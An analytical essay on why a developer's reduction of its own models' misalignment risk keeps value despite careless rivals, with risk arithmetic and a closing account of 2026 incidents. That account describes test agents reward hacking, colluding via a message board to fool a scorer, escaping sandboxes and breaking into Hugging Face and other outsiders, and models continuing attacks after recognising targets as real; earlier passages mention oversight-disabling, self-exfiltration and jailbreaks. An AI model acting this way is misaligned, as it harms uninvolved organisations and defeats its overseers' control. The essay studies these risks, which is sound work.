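# Reducing misalignment risk from one's own AI models when rivals show no restraint

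## The argument and the ideas it uses

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies and laboratories train them, mostly in the United States and China. Several of these developers have adopted safety policies, which set out how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what protections they will put in place before using or releasing them. The policies are largely voluntary. Following one takes a developer time and money, while its rivals (any other developers, Western or Chinese) may take no such precautions.

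This leads to the familiar objection that limits on Western developers are pointless if Chinese labs accept none. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the intuition behind it, that China would carry on at more or less the same rate until it took the lead. In a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the policy that follows from this fear is a mistake. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes secure by dismantling safety oversight and so dominating AI.

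The argument for reducing misalignment risk unilaterally starts from a difference between kinds of limits, which the objection overlooks. A developer can train its model to refuse a would-be poisoner, but the poisoner may ask a careless rival's model instead. It is much harder to see how a careless rival could undo the good a developer does by keeping its own system under control.

### How close Chinese labs are, and what limits they accept

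In late November 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers a wide range of benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Other measures show a smaller gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent.

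Chinese labs are this close behind American ones partly because they draw on American work, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk estimates that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. Given the current gap, a dangerous ability in an American model today is likely to appear in a Chinese one within a year, and quite possibly within six months.

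Chinese labs do accept some limits. In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments, which include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to find severe threats. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the text close to the commitments that Western companies made at the Seoul summit earlier that year, where Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. He also notes that the Seoul text, unlike the Chinese one, centres on red lines and what a company will do when a model crosses one. Shanghai AI Lab has since published a risk framework with the organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it to recent models, covers loss of control as well as misuse, and reports that none of the models crossed a red line.

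A signature is weak evidence of what the signer does, but the argument does not rely on good conduct in China. It should hold even if rivals take no care at all.

### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

Misalignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and causes harm that no human intended. In an early example, Singer reports that OpenAI's o1 model tried to deactivate its oversight mechanism in 5 percent of cases during tests. This did no damage, but an agent that did the same with access to a company's servers might do a lot.

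Loss of control is the severe case of misalignment, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. For example, a model might copy its own parameters to outside computers and keep running there after its developer has switched off the original. OpenAI's first safety framework listed the ability to "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security" as a reason to rate a model's autonomy as critical. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes that passage with approval.

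Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Singer mentions an early DeepSeek model that users could easily jailbreak (talk out of its refusals). It reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. Safety researchers worry more about a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon.

*Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, defines misuse as humans using AIs to do bad things and misalignment as AIs autonomously deciding to do bad things. The speaker proposes dropping the distinction because people will increasingly misuse AI by sending an agent off to act on its own, which will look much the same as misalignment. This is fair for some cases, but the distinction still matters here because the person behind misuse can pursue the same purpose with another model, whereas there is no such person behind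 misalignment.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Examples include refusals, classifiers (filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs), limits on access, monitoring, and deciding not to deploy the model.

### Absolute and marginal risk

How much a safeguard achieves depends on the comparison one makes. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a baseline situation. Developers mostly work with marginal risk, and the brief calls this sensible in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so nobody can estimate the absolute risk reliably, but a comparison may still be informative.

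The baseline can be a world without AI, the models of an earlier year, the company's own last model or a rival's current one. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group is trying to make a weapon and that a new model would give it a 4 percent chance of success. That 4 percent is the absolute risk in this scenario. The marginal risk could be almost anything up to that:

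| Baseline | Group's chance without the new model | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 3 points |
| Models of 2023 | 1.5% | 2.5 points |
| The company's own last model | 3% | 1 point |
| A rival's current model | 4% | 0 |

The model and the group are the same in every row. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts such comparisons into two types, "pre-AI" (for example, only 2023-level technology) and "post-AI" (the most risk-enabling models already available), and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. Under a post-AI baseline, each new model can look safe enough while total risk rises to a level nobody would have accepted at the start. The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* gives a crude version of the arithmetic, in which ten companies that each add 1 percent in a month together add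 10 percent.

The result is different for misalignment than for misuse. If the new model and a rival's model each have a 1 percent chance of causing a loss-of-control event, the new model adds 1 percentage point of risk compared with a world without AI. It adds very nearly as much compared with a world that already contains the rival's model, because an accident with one model does not make an accident with the other less likely. Williams and colleagues use the same figures and conclude that two such models could double the probability of a loss-of-control event. So the last row of the table, where the risk vanished, has no obvious counterpart for misalignment.

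### The premises

The argument can be set out in six steps.

1. A misaligned model causes harm through its own actions, with no malicious person directing it.
2. The model's developer decides whether to build it and whether to deploy it.
3. A rival's unsafe model does not do that harm in its place. It can only do harm of its own.
4. So a developer that removes the misalignment risk from its own model makes everyone safer, whatever its rivals do.
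5. A malicious user, by contrast, can choose among models, and can turn to a substitute when one model refuses.
6. So the value of a safeguard against misuse depends on which other models are available.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition. Step 2 is true while a model stays on its developer's own servers, but not once the developer publishes the weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can then download, run and modify) or a thief takes them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an account of how Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, Holden Karnofsky sees no plausible way for the company to protect its weights from theft by state-backed attackers within about two years, short of pausing development or something nearly as drastic.

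The argument depends mostly on step 3. *Marginal risk is BS* gives an analogy from biology. A laboratory has such poor security that it runs a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month, and then it learns of a second laboratory that is just as bad. This gives the first no reason to relax, because a leak from the second would cause a pandemic in addition to any the first caused. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The analogies are limited because pandemics and crashes can happen repeatedly, while a catastrophe that permanently ended human control could happen only once. If a rival's model were certain to cause that catastrophe, preventing one's own model from doing so would change little except who caused it. Interaction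 between models could also raise the value of restraint. The GovAI brief warns that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, in which case each model that does not escape lowers the danger from the others.

Step 5 has a fairly direct precedent. According to an article in Lawfare, within months of OpenAI's o1 the much smaller DeepSeek had roughly matched its results with a model that anyone can download and that therefore has fewer protections against misuse. The article adds that little harm came of it, because DeepSeek had reproduced general reasoning and nothing specifically dangerous. Ordinary customers already switch models. The startup Polsia moved most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax and cut its AI bill from a million dollars a month to 100,000, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Its founder said he would simply use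 Anthropic if cost were no object, which suggests that substitutes are good but imperfect. A poisoner's needs also differ from a startup's, and Williams and colleagues doubt that malicious users always know which model is weakest or can easily move to it.

### Who has made the argument

These steps came from several people, mostly in disputes about company policy. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. This follows the reasoning of steps 5 and 6, which OpenAI applied to every category of risk it tracked, including AI self-improvement. Writing that month, Mowshowitz accepted part of this reasoning. He agreed that once a rival has introduced a danger, some actions that would have increased risk no longer do. He did not accept that recklessness at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek makes the same conduct a good idea for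 OpenAI.

Two months later, in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that releasing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This estimate is relative to a world where no such open-weight models exist and closed models have strong safeguards, so it would be lower if others had already released similar models. It excludes the risk of AI takeover, which he thought was larger.

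The GovAI brief of October 2025 comes closest to making the whole argument. Williams and colleagues ask whether total risk would stay the same if a company lowered its protections to a rival's level, first for misuse and then for "autonomy risks" (their term for misalignment and loss of control). They say it might for misuse, under conditions they find questionable, and they think this is even less likely for autonomy risks.

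In February 2026 Anthropic separated the plans it expects to achieve whatever other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. This resembles the argument, but Anthropic's test is what one company can feasibly do. Its unilateral commitments include protections against chemical and biological misuse, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, although steps 5 and 6 would suggest that acting alone helps least against misuse.

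### Some value, constant value, enough

People who argue about unilateral restraint often conflate three claims: that a developer's restraint has some value, that its value stays the same whatever rivals do, and that it is enough to make the world safe.

The argument supports the claim that safeguards on one's own models have some value even when rivals show no restraint. It requires only that the model posed a real risk, that the safeguard removes part of that risk, and that the safeguard does not create as much risk elsewhere. Safeguards against misuse can also meet these conditions, to the extent that some malicious users fail to find a substitute for the model.

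The value of reducing one's own risk stays constant, however much risk rivals create, only if further conditions hold. One developer's failure must make another's neither more nor less likely, which is doubtful when all of them build with similar methods. The catastrophe must not be one that a rival would bring about anyway. And restraint must not slow the developer so much that careless rivals take the lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on this last condition. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Work that makes a model safer without delaying it avoids this difficulty, but a long pause does not.

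The argument does not show that one developer's restraint is enough, and defenders of voluntary policies generally do not claim that it is. Karnofsky writes that he never believed such policies could make AI risk very low on their own, only that they could make people safer. The objection about Chinese labs relies on treating an insufficient measure as useless. If five developers each run a 1 percent risk of a loss-of-control event and one reduces its own risk to zero, the total risk falls by about a fifth, even though the risk from the other four is unchanged.

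## How misalignment risks from several developers add up

If five developers each run an independent 1 percent risk of a loss-of-control event, the chance of at least one event is 4.90 percent, slightly less than the sum of their risks. If one of them eliminates its own risk, that chance falls to 3.94 percent, a drop of 0.96 percentage points rather than a full point. The 0.04-point difference is tiny here, but it grows when the other developers' risks are larger, and it is zero for some kinds of harm.

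Let p be the chance that a developer's own model causes a certain harm over some fixed period, and q the chance that a rival's model causes it. The developer can lower p by its own choices. For misalignment, unlike misuse, lowering p does not change q.

### Harms the world can recover from

Some failures do damage that people can repair, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's servers or deletes records. They can also happen many times. If a failure of the developer's own model costs L and a failure of the rival's model costs M, the expected loss is

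pL + qM

and cutting p to p′ saves (p − p′)L. Neither q nor M appears in the saving. Suppose, with invented figures, that each failure costs 1 billion dollars and each model has a 10 percent chance of failing in a year. The expected loss is 200 million dollars. If the developer cuts its own risk to 1 percent, the expected loss falls to 110 million, a saving of 90 million. With a perfectly safe rival it would fall from 100 million to 10 million, and with a rival at 50 percent from 600 million to 510 million. The saving is 90 million in each case.

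Expected losses add even if the two failures tend to happen together. A flaw shared by both models would make it more likely that both fail in the same year, and also that neither does, but the average loss would be the same.

*You Can Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) uses acid rain as an example of this structure. Two countries each produce pollution that falls on both, and each country's pollution has a 10 percent chance of causing each of them a loss of 1,000. If neither cleans up, each expects to lose 200. A country that cleans up lowers its own expected loss by 100, whether or not its neighbour does the same.

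Many everyday failures of AI models also add up in this way. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice and harm to users' mental health, and they expect such harms to grow with the number of people exposed to risky models. If a second company lowers its protections because a first already has, it adds to the total harm.

Simply adding risks together works best when each loss is small compared with the whole economy. The economists Martin and Pindyck show that considering catastrophes one at a time can lead to policies that are far from optimal. One reason is that a huge loss leaves everyone poorer, which changes how much the next loss hurts and how much people can afford to spend on preventing it.

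### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Addition fails more seriously if the harm is permanent. Once people have lost control of AI for good, a second model cannot take it from them again. The world escapes only if neither model causes the catastrophe. If the two risks are independent, the chance of escaping is (1 − p)(1 − q), so the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq.

The term pq is the chance that both models would fail. Simple addition counts those cases twice, so the formula takes them away once. If the developer cuts its own risk from p to p′, the total risk falls by

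(p − p′)(1 − q).

The factor 1 − q is the chance that the rival's model does not cause the catastrophe. The developer's care changes the outcome only in that case.

If the developer and its rival each pose a 10 percent risk (p = q = 10 percent), the chance that neither risk materializes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, so the total risk is 19 percent. If the developer cuts its own risk to 1 percent, that chance rises to 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.1 percent and the total risk falls to 10.9 percent, a reduction of 8.1 points. If the rival posed no risk, the same work would lower the total from 10 percent to 1 percent, a reduction of 9 points.

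Suppose that, out of 1,000 possible futures, the developer's model would cause a catastrophe in 100 and the rival's model would cause one in 100. If 10 futures belong to both groups, catastrophe strikes in 190. The developer's safety work prevents 90 of its model's 100 failures, but the rival's model still causes a catastrophe in 9 of those 90 futures, so the work saves 81. The rival's carelessness therefore reduces the benefit of the work by only a tenth. The reduction could be much greater if the rival's failure were nearly certain or came from the same flaw as the developer's own.

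Heal and Kunreuther find the same discount in an example with nuclear reactors. Two small neighbouring countries have one reactor each, and a meltdown in either would ruin both. With a 10 percent chance of a meltdown at each reactor and a loss of 1,000, each country expects to lose 190 if neither invests in safeguards. Making its own reactor safe is worth 100 to a country if its neighbour's reactor is safe, and 90 if it is not. If the safeguards cost 95, each country will buy them only if it expects the other to.

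Those figures count only what a country gains for itself. A safe reactor also protects the neighbour by the same amount, so one country's safeguards are worth 180 to the two together even when the other country does nothing. Safeguards that cost 150 would then be worth buying for the pair but not for either country alone. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. A careless rival weakens a selfish developer's reasons for caution, but the value of that caution to everyone else can still be many times its cost.

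More encouragingly, the formula implies that one developer's restraint makes a rival's restraint more valuable. In the 10 percent example, a rival that cut its risk to 1 percent would lower the total by 8.1 points if the first developer had done nothing, and by 8.91 points if the first developer had already made the same cut. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when this effect can lead to tipping, where one participant's investing in protection makes it worthwhile for all the others to invest too. The participant most able to start this is the one whose carelessness does the most expected harm to the rest. Tipping requires rivals to weigh the danger to themselves and believe the estimates, so a developer cannot count on it with rivals who take no care at all.

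### The chance of survival

A developer that reduces its own risk raises the chance of survival by the same proportion whatever risk its rivals pose, because the chance of surviving several independent dangers is the product of the chances of surviving each one. In the example, the chance of survival rises by one tenth, from 81 percent to 89.1 percent. Without the rival it would also rise by one tenth, from 90 percent to 99 percent.

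People are bad at judging their combined chance of surviving several independent risks. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to imagine directing an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Participants divided an imaginary 100 million dollars among projects against three independent disasters, aiming to maximise the chance that none occurred. The 783 people who completed the first experiment sensibly gave more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. The error persisted when the researchers reworded the task to emphasise the chances of survival.

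Suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one disaster and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, independent one. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent improves the chance of surviving both more than raising the 40 percent to 80 percent does, because 9 percent of 40 percent is 3.6 percent, whereas 4 percent of 80 percent is only 3.2 percent.

Removing a point of risk from the most dangerous developer lowers the total risk slightly more than removing a point from a safer one. If a developer's own risk is 1 percent and its rival's is 10 percent, taking a point off the rival's risk lowers the total by 0.99 of a point, and taking a point off its own lowers the total by 0.90. That is some reason to share safety methods with a careless rival, if the rival would use them. But the best way to divide spending also depends on how much it would reduce each risk, and a developer can usually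 do far more about its own model than about anyone else's.

### More than two developers

With n developers, whose risks are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If the first developer cuts its risk from p₁ to p₁′, the total falls by

(p₁ − p₁′) × (1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

When a developer cuts its own risk, each additional careless rival shrinks the resulting drop in total risk by a small proportion. The table shows this effect for a developer that cuts its own risk from 10 percent to 1 percent while every rival stays at 10 percent.

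| Number of rivals | Total risk before | Total risk after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 1 | 19% | 10.9% | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 27.1% | 19.8% | 7.3 points |
| 4 | 41.0% | 35.0% | 5.9 points |
| 9 | 65.1% | 61.6% | 3.5 points |

With nine careless rivals (the bottom row), the developer's work keeps about 39 percent of its value. The world is in great danger with or without that work, but the work still lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe by 3.5 percentage points, which is a large reduction by ordinary standards.

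In a large enough group, the value does disappear. Heal and Kunreuther show this for a computer network in which any infected machine can infect all the others. If no other machine is protected, the benefit of protecting one approaches zero as the network grows, because infection from elsewhere becomes almost certain. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, so AI is much closer to the top of the table than to this limit. The size of each risk also matters. If every rival posed a 1 percent risk, a developer would need 69 rivals before its own safety work lost half its value.

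### Models that escape together

Williams and colleagues say that a second model with a 1 percent risk could double the chance of a loss-of-control event. That is nearly exact, since two independent 1 percent risks give a total of 1.99 percent.

The 1 percent is an illustration, and the brief gives no estimate of the real figure. The doubling also assumes that the failures happen together no more often than chance would predict. Developers who train their models in similar ways may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second model adds less than a full point.

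In the brief, Williams and colleagues also suggest that escaped models might help each other and even produce hybrids harder to control than the originals, but they give no evidence about how likely this is. Two escaped models might instead compete for the same computers or alarm governments into acting sooner.

A hypothetical example can still illustrate how much this effect could add to the total risk. Suppose each of two models has a 10 percent chance of escaping, and a model that escapes alone has a 10 percent chance of causing a permanent catastrophe. Each model then carries a 1 percent risk, as in the GovAI example. If two escaped models do not affect each other, the total risk is 1.99 percent. If they help each other enough to raise the chance of catastrophe to 50 percent when both escape, the total risk is 2.3 percent.

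The increase is small because both models escape in only 1 percent of cases, but the effect on the value of restraint is larger. If one developer cuts its own model's chance of escaping from 10 percent to 1 percent, the total risk falls by 1.17 percentage points, from 2.3 percent to 1.13 percent. Without a rival, the same cut would reduce the risk by only 0.9 points. The careless rival makes the developer's caution more valuable in this case because preventing an escape also removes a possible accomplice for the rival's model.

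Let a be the chance that one escaped model causes the catastrophe alone, and b the chance that two together cause it. In general, a rival raises the value of the developer's caution if b is more than twice a, and lowers it if b is less than twice a. In the example, b is five times a. If the two models' chances were independent, b would be 19 percent, just under twice a, which is why the ordinary formula gives a small discount. The real values of a and b are unknown, so the interaction that Williams and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt that the discount always applies, but it doesn't show that rivals' carelessness generally makes restraint more valuable.

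### Two careless virus laboratories

*Marginal risk is BS*, by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, compares two careless laboratories, and calculating their risk over a year supports the comparison. If each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month, the chance of at least one pandemic within twelve months is 11.4 percent for one laboratory and 21.4 percent for both. If the first laboratory fixes its security completely, the total chance falls by 10 points. The expected number of pandemics falls from 0.24 to 0.12 a year, and this reduction is the same whatever the other laboratory's risk.

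The comparison's force is partly moral. If a laboratory director answered a complaint about broken seals by pointing out, correctly, that a laboratory across town was worse, nobody would be persuaded, because the director is responsible for leaks from their own building.

Biosecurity is slightly less strict about this than Krueger's example suggests. Williams and colleagues point out that people in the field occasionally take into account what others are already doing. They may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus, whereas work on a new pathogen would bring new risks. But Williams and colleagues add that biosecurity research is stringently regulated, unlike frontier AI. The reasoning about added risk also concerns whether another laboratory may start work under those rules, not whether existing laboratories may weaken their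 containment.

In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), a former senior health official from the Trump administration says that more laboratories are doing this kind of research than before, despite the political backlash against experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Every new laboratory adds its own chance of an accident, which makes the overall problem harder, but careful containment at the existing laboratories is no less useful.

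Krueger's laboratories have a fixed monthly risk, but an AI developer's risk changes as its models become more capable. The same lapse in oversight may be harmless with one model and disastrous with the next.

### Why more capable models raise the stakes

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates several ways in which greater capability raises the danger. The first is a higher chance that a model is seriously misaligned, meaning that it strategically deceives and works against its developer without the developer noticing this or training it away. More capable models can do more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read, which makes it easier to hide a plan. Redwood Research also expects further gains in capability to come increasingly from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as training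 by trial and error on very long tasks.

Developers will also give better models more to do. Today people check much of what models produce, especially where a mistake would be expensive, and they limit what the models can access. A more capable model saves more money when it runs without supervision, so companies will want to run many copies of it with wide access and few checks, which gives a misaligned model more chances to do damage.

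Finally, a more capable model is more likely to succeed if it tries to cause harm. It may be able to slowly weaken a company's computer security, or sabotage safety research, while appearing to do its assigned work. It is also more likely to escape its developer's control. To take over the world after escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity, which only a very capable system could do. Redwood Research points out that this would be true even if a company were as reckless as possible and its model escaped easily.

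A model causes a takeover only if it is misaligned, has the opportunity and is able to succeed. These factors multiply, so if each becomes twice as likely, the risk grows eightfold. Redwood Research therefore expects risk to rise quickly around the point when AI can replace a large share of human intellectual work. It roughly guesses that, at a company making no special effort against hidden misalignment, a model that triples the pace of AI research and development would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of AI takeover. The figure is about 5 percent for a model that speeds up the research tenfold, and about 25 percent for one just able to automate it completely. These numbers, described in the post as "very uncertain", are one person's judgement and are not based on measurement.

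If we treat the risks as plain probabilities, the formula for two developers gives the benefit of restraint at each level of risk. The table assumes that a developer and its rival have equally capable models, and that the developer cuts its own risk by nine tenths while the rival does nothing.

| Effect of the models on AI research | Risk from each model, no special effort | Total risk before | Total risk after | Saving |
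|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times faster | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.27% | 0.22 points |
| 10 times faster | 5% | 9.75% | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Full automation | 25% | 43.75% | 26.9% | 16.9 points |

The rival's carelessness removes almost none of the benefit in the top row and a quarter of it in the bottom row. Over the same range, the benefit itself grows about 75-fold. For a developer deciding whether its own precautions matter, the growth in capability has a far larger effect than the rival's carelessness.

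The two developers may not be equally capable. Chinese labs, for example, currently trail the best American ones by some months. Suppose the leader's model speeds up research tenfold and the follower's threefold, and neither company makes a special effort to reduce risk. By Redwood Research's guesses, the leader then accounts for nearly all of the danger. If the leader cut its risk by nine tenths, the total would fall by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 if the follower did the same. In this case, a leader that cites its rivals' carelessness is citing the smaller part of the problem, at least until they catch up.

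Redwood Research also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before models are capable enough to make the overall risk high, though it is less confident if people can still read the models' reasoning. If it is right, the first bad failures would mostly do damage that the world can repair, and a developer's precautions would be equally valuable whatever its rivals did. Rivals' risk would significantly reduce the value of those precautions later, as permanent catastrophe became possible. With two equally careless developers, as in the table, the reduction in total risk from one developer's 90 percent cut grows until each model's initial risk reaches 50 percent, then shrinks.

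## What developers' own agents did to outsiders in 2026

In 2026 AI agents from several American developers broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in building or testing them. Most of the agents were taking hacking tests at the time, and the known damage was small enough to repair. These incidents are a test of the first three steps of the argument, which are that a misaligned model does harm through its own actions, that its developer decides whether it gets the chance, and that a rival's model would not have done the same harm in its place.

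The relevant facts about each incident are which developer's model was involved, whether anyone intended the harm, who suffered it, and whether that developer's restraint would have prevented it regardless of what its rivals did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

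According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had been testing two models. An internal research prototype, which it never intended to release, did most of the damage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that were supposed to have no internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

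Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave notes for agents in other sandboxes. The notes grew into a message board, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed there were among those 198.

Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

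The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag the wrong way. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had not set up that check. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer, with one agent handing out many of the assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find the solutions. The agents had no apparent interest in harming Hugging Face, and many joined in after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

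Hugging Face bore most of the harm. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production workers (the programs that process users' datasets), copied credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Security expert Schneier (2026) reports in a blog post, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, that the damage to customers was limited to five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. The agents also took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, used a stranger's account on another service to store files, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

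OpenAI's staff instructed the agents to hack only a designated test target. Nobody at the company wanted them to go further, so there was no human plan that someone could have carried out with another company's model. OpenAI is still responsible for what its agents did. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging the company under American computer crime law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that he also describes as an experiment that escaped the lab.

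### What OpenAI could have done

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. By late May, a team inside the company had seen agents leaving notes for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal software service, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack grew out of runs that started on 8 July.

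The main finding of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is this failure to act. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. If it had suspended the tests until it understood the earlier incidents, these agents would not have attacked Hugging Face in July, regardless of what any Chinese lab was doing.

The incident stemmed partly from how OpenAI had trained the research model. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. This is called reward hacking, when a model scores well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior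 that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had.

OpenAI could have corrected its training and sandboxes without any rival's cooperation, but refusing to release the research model would have achieved nothing, since the company had no plans to release it. Step 2 of the argument mentions decisions to build and deploy a model, but it also needs to cover testing and internal use, when a developer may be running its most capable model with the fewest protections.

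OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability so that it can design protections against people who would misuse them. In this incident, that testing exposed outsiders to misalignment risk. Safety tests can themselves cause harm if a developer runs them carelessly.

Step 3 is well supported in this case. There is no sign that another developer's agents would have broken into Hugging Face that weekend if OpenAI's had not. Another developer could have had a similar accident with the same flawed test, but that would have been a second break-in at Hugging Face.

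### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three cases of its Claude models breaking into real organisations. In August it found a fourth case, dating from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

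An outside partner built all four tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, so the models could get online without bypassing any barrier.

| Model | What it did | Who bore the harm | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | The systems' owners, whom Anthropic does not name | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
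| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | The company, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public website | The owners of 15 systems that installed it, among them a security company | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
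| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | That company | Stopped |

In July Anthropic thought these cases were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models repeatedly described the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. It later changed its mind, finding in a second assessment that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to complete their task.

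In experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also restarted the internal model that had stopped by itself. It kept attacking in most of the new runs, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

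Nobody at Anthropic or its partner intended these break-ins, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened if it had properly isolated the tests from the internet. Better behaviour by the models would have given a second layer of protection. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world, but a drop of that size would be worth having whatever other companies' models did.

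Anthropic's accidents added to the harm that OpenAI's agents did. They did not affect Hugging Face, and the companies they did affect would have suffered just as much if OpenAI had been perfectly careful. The two developers' risks were still partly linked, since Anthropic began looking for accidents only because OpenAI had reported one. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter cites a delay of about three months in finding the earliest case, which grew to about seven when the January incident was discovered. A developer that reports its failures openly may therefore reduce its rivals' risk as well as its own, if the rivals are willing to look for similar failures.

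### Other cases in which developers' agents reached outsiders

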